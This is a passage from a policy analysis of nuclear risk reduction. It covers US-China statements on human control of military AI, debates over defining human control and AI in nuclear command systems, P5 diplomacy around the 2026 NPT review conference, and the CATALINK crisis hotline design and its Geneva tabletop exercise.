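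India's position is less clear. Its foreign secretary promised human control at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva less than three months after the abstention. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, interprets the abstention as a demand for rules that reflect the views of nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. This fits India's long-standing objection to unequal treaties, but Ballawar is a former ministry official writing in a personal capacity.

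RSIS takes the opposition as a sign that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations that nuclear-armed states want to avoid. Governments also vote against texts they consider useless, so the votes alone do not prove this. The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

### The US-China talks of November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. They had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He called this one of the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

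Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that "SI", the administration's term for superintelligence, should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "in control", and Bessent did not define a major action.

According to Voice of America's November 2026 report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* in December 2026 that China's account did say the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but this is a general principle with no specific rule for military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that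 neither side has explained how the understanding will work. For now, the agreement is a weaker basis for planning than the 2024 statement because officials in the two countries have no shared text to put into practice.

### Are the promises aimed at the right danger?

Ford calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit". He thinks national leaders are very unlikely to give a computer the authority to start a nuclear war, so they lose little by promising not to. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) also argues that this is unlikely, because elected leaders would face a public outcry and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions. This supports Ford's view, although secret projects might not appear in such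 requests.

Ford also gives the best reply. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, and he can imagine a case for full autonomy once an all-out nuclear war has begun, when a state might want machines to find and destroy the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible. He admits that this would violate the Biden-Xi statement but doubts that anyone would care by then. Yet a government would have to design, buy and test such a system in peacetime, when the promise could still stop it. The promise therefore rules out something that a military planner might want.

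Ford is more worried about AI in conventional war. Software that selects targets for military advantage might recommend striking a command centre that also controls nuclear forces, and the country attacked might think a nuclear attack had begun. This is a strong argument for the 2021 recommendations on cyberattacks and entanglement, which address that danger more directly than a commitment to human control over launches.

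He sees possible benefits from using AI in nuclear decision-making. A president facing an apparent attack has a limited set of prepared options and only minutes to change them. Software could help create an alternative, such as one that spares certain targets, and estimate the civilian harm. The benefit depends on the president being able to question the estimates, which automation bias and time pressure would make harder.

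Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, agrees that autonomous launch is comparatively easy to prohibit. He worries about the information that reaches the leader. Errors could spread from one AI model to another, or begin in intelligence and conventional systems outside NC3. An analyst might use a language model for a routine assessment that is later used in nuclear planning, without anyone recording that AI had shaped it. A leader could then keep the commitment to human control without knowing that there was AI output to check. At a minimum, he wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

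Shanahan still wants leaders to make clear public promises of human oversight, and he treats the 2024 statement as a first step. The P3 wording could support his broader aim because it already covers actions that inform a decision, but governments would have to specify which ones.

Su and colleagues find that states have not yet explained which actions must remain under human control or agreed on what the main terms mean. A person "in the loop" must authorise an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" supervises an automated process and can stop it. Supervision "on the loop" would offer little protection after missiles were launched, because nobody can recall them. Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition.

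The term "AI" is also ambiguous, so two governments could make the same promise about it and apply it to different systems. In July 2025, Mishra called the integration of AI into NC3 broad because she counted the threat-tracking tools that feed NC3. Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems, but he was distinguishing direct integration from use in neighbouring systems. RSIS limits the term to systems trained on large datasets, which would exclude much of the older rule-based warning software.

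Some vagueness helped states agree, and demanding exact definitions could delay any agreement for years. Su and colleagues suggest discussing human control one nuclear function at a time, separately from the long UN debate on autonomous weapons. They also propose a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal. The ban might have to cover any platform able to carry nuclear weapons, so that states could not evade it by calling a system conventional.

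Kimball goes further and proposes a formal, ideally binding commitment to human control. He also proposes automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, regular reports on AI use in nuclear operations, and independent audits. The audits would address the lack of verification most directly, but they would also require nuclear-armed states to show outsiders some of their most secret systems. None of those states voted for Resolution 80/23, even though the reports it called for were voluntary.

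## Talks among the five nuclear powers and a shared crisis hotline

Mishra wants the five nuclear powers (the P5) to discuss crisis communication regularly and eventually to adopt a system that all nuclear-armed states could share. A hotline is one of the less demanding measures she supports, because a government can join one without admitting auditors to its command centres or defining human control. It is also the measure she has developed in most detail.

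### The case for talks among the five

Much of this diplomacy would run through the P5 Process, the group's regular talks on its duties under the NPT. Participants in the ELN's March 2021 workshop thought these talks could be stronger and also wanted regular dialogue between the United States and Russia. In their summary, Mishra and colleagues recommend that the P5 discuss their nuclear postures, meaning how they arrange and ready their forces. They also urge the nuclear-weapon states to make sure military AI supports strategic stability. The summary includes no proposed agenda or format for either discussion.

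Mishra made the case in a commentary under her own name for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, after Russia blocked the final document of the 2022 NPT review conference. She called risk reduction the "logical prelude" to building the trust that disarmament requires, and expected that the P5 would need codes of conduct for new military technologies. She was also encouraged that the blocked draft called for "crisis-proof communication lines", although diplomats had accepted only that phrase.

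Her next essay, *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2022), written with Alexa Wehsener, her colleague at the Institute for Security and Technology, is more doubtful and more useful. It draws on a webinar about why nuclear powers disagree over what makes them safer. Todd Sechser argued there that Washington and Moscow built hotlines because early Cold War crises had frightened them both. China has had no comparable experience. Tong Zhao explained that Beijing sees risk as part of deterrence, so a state that feels threatened has less reason to make a crisis safer. He added that Chinese officials suspect that hotlines have weaknesses an adversary could exploit.

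Better engineering might ease suspicion about hidden weaknesses, but it would not persuade a government that benefits from its rival's fear. Mishra and Wehsener present CATALINK, IST's design for a shared hotline, as one possible solution, or at least a topic for discussion.

### Two routes to a shared hotline

In her January 2023 paper, Mishra complained that "placating statements" by the P5 had not led to concrete measures. In December 2021, the P5 had added strategic risk reduction to their working group on nuclear doctrines, according to the European Leadership Network's *Working paper on strategic risk reduction*. In a joint paper that month, the P5 supported bilateral crisis channels. The P3 went a little further in 2022 and offered to work on secure channels "among the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states". Mishra takes this as support for the kind of channel CATALINK would provide,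 but the P3 could also fulfil their offer by improving separate bilateral lines.

One of her proposals is for the P5 Process to add a separate workstream on crisis communication that meets every year. Officials would discuss how messages enter their own decision-making, which she said they had not yet done in practical terms. They could also plan joint risk reduction centres, offices that exchange notifications about military activity. She wanted the P5 to build on their January 2022 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" by declaring their willingness to develop a multilateral system. They could later write CATALINK into their nuclear doctrines.

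P5 representatives toured the American risk reduction centre in 2012, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026). The five states still had no joint centre ten years later, so a lack of knowledge about how one works was probably not the obstacle.

Mishra also proposed a working group with the Stockholm Initiative, 16 states without nuclear weapons that campaign for practical steps towards disarmament. Because the war in Ukraine had damaged cooperation among the P5, she suggested that the P3 do the preparatory work. The P3 and the Stockholm states could set up the group in June 2023, alongside an NPT meeting in Vienna. The group would give non-nuclear states a way to hold the nuclear powers to account and allow experts from both sides to exchange technical knowledge.

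This would have been easier to start than a project that needed Russian and Chinese consent, but a hotline that three NATO allies had promoted first might have looked like a Western project to Moscow and Beijing, whose participation matters most. The proposed partners were also not neutral about the design. Switzerland and Germany belong to the Stockholm Initiative, and their foreign ministries fund CATALINK and paid for Mishra's paper, as the paper acknowledges.

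### What existing hotlines lack

Mishra relies on Walker and Wehsener (2022), in *To the Point of Failure*, for four ways in which crisis communication can break down. She lists them without examples, but it is easy to think of some:

- **Operational:** staff send a message to the wrong office.
- **Accidental:** a ship's anchor cuts a cable.
- **Adversarial:** a hacker blocks the line.
- **Institutional:** nobody on duty has the authority to reply.

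New equipment can do a lot to protect a hotline against cut cables and hackers, but much less when an official is afraid to answer it.

Mishra also complains that no channel links all the nuclear-armed states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists eight bilateral hotlines between them. Russia has lines to the United States, France, the United Kingdom and China. The United States also has lines to China and India, and India has lines to Pakistan and China. The nine states form 36 pairs, so 28 have no hotline on this list. Israel and North Korea do not appear on it.

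The gaps are much smaller within the P5. Five of their ten pairs have a listed hotline, and three of the others are allies with plenty of other ways to talk. China and France, and China and Britain, are the only non-allied pairs without one. A P5-only hotline would therefore add few new connections. Its main benefits would be better equipment and the ability to send one message to several leaders at once.

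Historical evidence suggests that hotlines help, but doesn't prove it. American and Soviet leaders set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Neither war turned nuclear, but no one can know whether the hotline helped prevent that. IST acknowledges that hotlines have not resolved conflicts and claims only that they have helped to limit escalation.

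### One message through CATALINK

The idea for CATALINK came from Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, at a 2019 workshop at Stanford University. The project's report, the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), describes a voluntary system that would supplement existing hotlines. It has three parts: the Puck, a small text-messaging device for each leader; the Broker, which chooses a route for each message; and ROCCS, a backup network.

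Suppose that an explosion has destroyed a missile base, that undersea cables have failed, and that a president wants to tell two rival leaders that the explosion was an accident. The system would work as follows:

1. Before any crisis, the leaders exchange encryption keys in person. A key is a string of characters that allows one device to recognise and decode messages from another.
2. The president types a text message on the Puck and selects both rivals as recipients. Nobody else can read it.
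3. The Broker looks for the fastest secure route. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* lists satellites, commercial networks, fibre-optic lines and radio among its options.
4. If those routes fail, the Broker uses ROCCS, the Resilient Omni Frequency Crisis Communications System. This is a mesh network, in which many relay points pass messages along, so a message can travel around a broken one.
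5. Within minutes, the other leaders' Pucks alert them. They use the keys to check who sent the message, confirm that they have received it, and have it translated.
6. They can then reply at once.

The keys are the main protection against AI-made impersonation. The first version carries only text, so a forger could not use even a perfect copy of the president's voice, and could not send a text without the key. IST says the simplicity of the code also helps, because it gives intruders fewer ways in. IST plans to use mathematical proofs to show that the hardware and software do what their designers specified.

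Even a perfect key proves only that the message came from someone who holds it. The president could still be lying or mistaken. If the explosion was sabotage but the president sincerely believed otherwise, CATALINK would still transmit the false account.

IST addresses the Chinese suspicion of hidden weaknesses by letting each state build its own equipment. Engineers could inspect the open-source code, buy parts from suppliers they trust and maintain the devices themselves. This arrangement is sensible for the Puck, but it cannot cover ROCCS, which has to cross borders and which IST expects states to own and maintain jointly. Encryption would prevent a hostile government from reading messages that passed through its relays, but that government could still switch the relays off. Governments that may barely be speaking would also have to meet to exchange keys.

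### What IST has built

CATALINK is not yet a working hotline. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has published prototype code and says it is still developing a prototype Puck and ROCCS network. It plans to invite outside experts to attack the prototypes before any state relies on them. In *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller Spotlights “CATALINK”* (2025), which announced a promotional film, IST called the system a blueprint and the technology viable. In *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), IST acknowledges that nobody has yet attempted a hotline secure and trusted enough for every nuclear-armed state, and it was still looking for state supporters.

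In a joint text, IST and the European Leadership Network described the project as past the conceptual stage and ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. Governments could review the design now, but before relying on it in a war, they would want to see it carry messages through damaged networks.

IST held a technical workshop on this problem in November 2024. Steins reports in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* that participants advised seeking technical feedback from engineers in other countries, including Russia and China. They also suggested studying mesh networks of satellites, which could carry messages if equipment on the ground failed. The advice about Russian and Chinese engineers matters more, because those countries would have to trust the result and the project was already five years old.

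### The Geneva exercise of February 2026

On 18 February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) brought diplomats, policy experts and technologists to Geneva to test how leaders might communicate when their equipment failed. IST's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed states. The crisis began with damage to undersea cables, which cut internet and secure military connections. More failures followed over several turns, while participants received incomplete and unreliable information.

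According to IST's preliminary findings, participants found it increasingly hard to tell deliberate deception from accidental breakdown. That distinction affected whether they should respond with diplomacy or force. Some tried to reach the other side through social media and public speeches, but these raised new doubts about credibility. Intermediaries and diplomats could help confirm that a message was genuine, but this took time that leaders might not have.

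IST concluded that the lack of a trusted and resilient channel could speed up escalation. This is plausible, but the exercise was a weak test of it. The organisers had decided in advance that communications would fail, so the exercise could not show how likely such failures are. Its participants were not national leaders responsible for real forces and accountable to voters. IST also develops CATALINK, the hotline it presented as the remedy. Its account does not give the number of participants or describe a comparison group with a working hotline. Running the same crisis with and without CATALINK would be more informative, especially if some players had reasons to lie.

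The exercise illustrates how a government that loses contact with a rival also loses the easiest way to find out why, a problem that Mishra's paper mentions only briefly. CATALINK's confirmation of receipt could help because the sender would at least know that the message had arrived.

### Would leaders answer, and who would be missing?

David Helvey, a former senior Pentagon official, told the Geneva workshop that hotlines depend on trust, shared incentives and people who already have authority to speak when a crisis begins. Without these, even a resilient military line will fail if one side hesitates to respond. CATALINK would reach leaders directly, which avoids some of the delay in a military hierarchy, but a leader may still want to consult advisers or may deliberately stay silent.

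*What we got wrong about nuclear risk reduction*, an opinion article in The Hill prompted by the war in Ukraine, raises the related objection that existing tools address misperception and accidents and are not suited to Vladimir Putin's intentional risk-taking. A hotline cannot change the mind of a leader who wants the other side to be afraid. It could still carry an offer to stop, and such a leader may also need to explain an accident. IST's essay cites confidential contacts between the White House and Putin's aides during the war, which suggests that hostile governments sometimes want to talk.

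Non-nuclear states also fear that risk reduction will replace disarmament. Mishra calls the two compatible in her commentary, but the P5's conduct at the 2026 review conference gave these states new reasons for suspicion.

OUPblog's *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* criticises the term "risk reduction", arguing that nobody can measure nuclear risk reliably and that governments with the opposite aims to campaigners can use the same language. On this view, supporters of hotlines should just argue for hotlines. This advice would suit Mishra's proposal well, since the case for a secure line does not depend on calculating how much it lowers the chance of war.

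The four nuclear-armed states outside the P5 would have no seat in either of Mishra's forums, although two of them, India and Pakistan, fought each other in May 2025. IST says it designed CATALINK for all nine states and that the system would be useful even if only a few adopted it. Starting with the P5 may be practical because they already meet. But neither of Mishra's routes includes a step for adding the other four, and it is hard to see why they would trust a system whose rules the P5 had settled without them.

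### The 2026 NPT conference and the state of the P5 Process

There is no public sign that governments adopted either route. The P5 have announced no annual workstream on crisis communication, and there is no record of the working group that Mishra hoped to see in Vienna. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) did take its case to diplomats. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes a dialogue on nuclear crises that IST co-hosted at the UN during an NPT meeting, and a dinner with heads of delegation.

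The P5 have continued to meet. Russia chaired working-level meetings in Riyadh and Geneva in 2024, and China held an expert meeting on nuclear doctrines in Dubai that December. Britain became chair in September 2025 and had convened two meetings by the end of the year. But as of April 2026, the five had not agreed on a joint statement since January 2022, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

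Sahil Shah gave a more detailed account that month in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026). He wrote that in the risk reduction talks the five had mostly described the causes of risk, on which they are unlikely to agree, and that the doctrine talks consisted largely of formal presentations. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted new measures, although both had recently been willing to discuss specific tools. No multilateral crisis channel existed.

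Shah proposed that the P5 start by listing their existing channels, sharing advice on maintenance and developing backup routes. They could then explore a multilateral platform. He also wanted P5 delegations to include technologists, and perhaps a working group on AI, which could develop minimum standards for human control. These steps resemble Mishra's workstream and would be easier to accept, because no state would have to endorse CATALINK at the start. Shah also advises IST, so his support for a multilateral channel is not independent of hers.

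The review conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the draft forward.

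Another problem, besides the dispute over Iran, was the P5's stance on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball write that the P5, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their nuclear weapons. The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" that might reduce strategic risks and help later arms control. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise blames P5 resistance to serious talk of disarmament, as well as the Iran war. The P5's use of cooperation to weaken their own obligations is close to what Sri Lanka and South Africa had feared in 2022.

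The five powers did not agree on what to discuss next. On 21 May the P3 encouraged all five to hold multilateral talks on strategic stability and adopt concrete risk reduction measures. China's disarmament chief had already said his country had "no interest" in such talks, which he saw as an American attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament. After the conference, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the conditions for a substantive dialogue were lacking, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). Viet was more hopeful and saw a growing interest in risk reduction among the five despite their divisions, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

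France, the next chair, put strategic risk reduction on its agenda for the year. Officials from the five met in New York in the week of 5 October, diplomats told the Arms Control Association (*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). The meeting was meant to help them understand one another's doctrines and postures better, as the ELN workshop had recommended in 2021. On 8 October, at a public event in New York, a senior American official repeated accusations that China and Russia had conducted secret nuclear tests. By November, none of the five governments had publicly said what they discussed at the meeting or whether they agreed on anything.

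American officials say Washington has also been talking directly to Beijing about China's growing arsenal. In September, the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Bilateral arrangements are quicker to negotiate than a system for nine states, but they would not let leaders address several rivals at once. The P5 could still take up Shah's modest first steps under the French chair. The next preparatory meeting for an NPT review is not until 2028, and the next full conference is in 2031.
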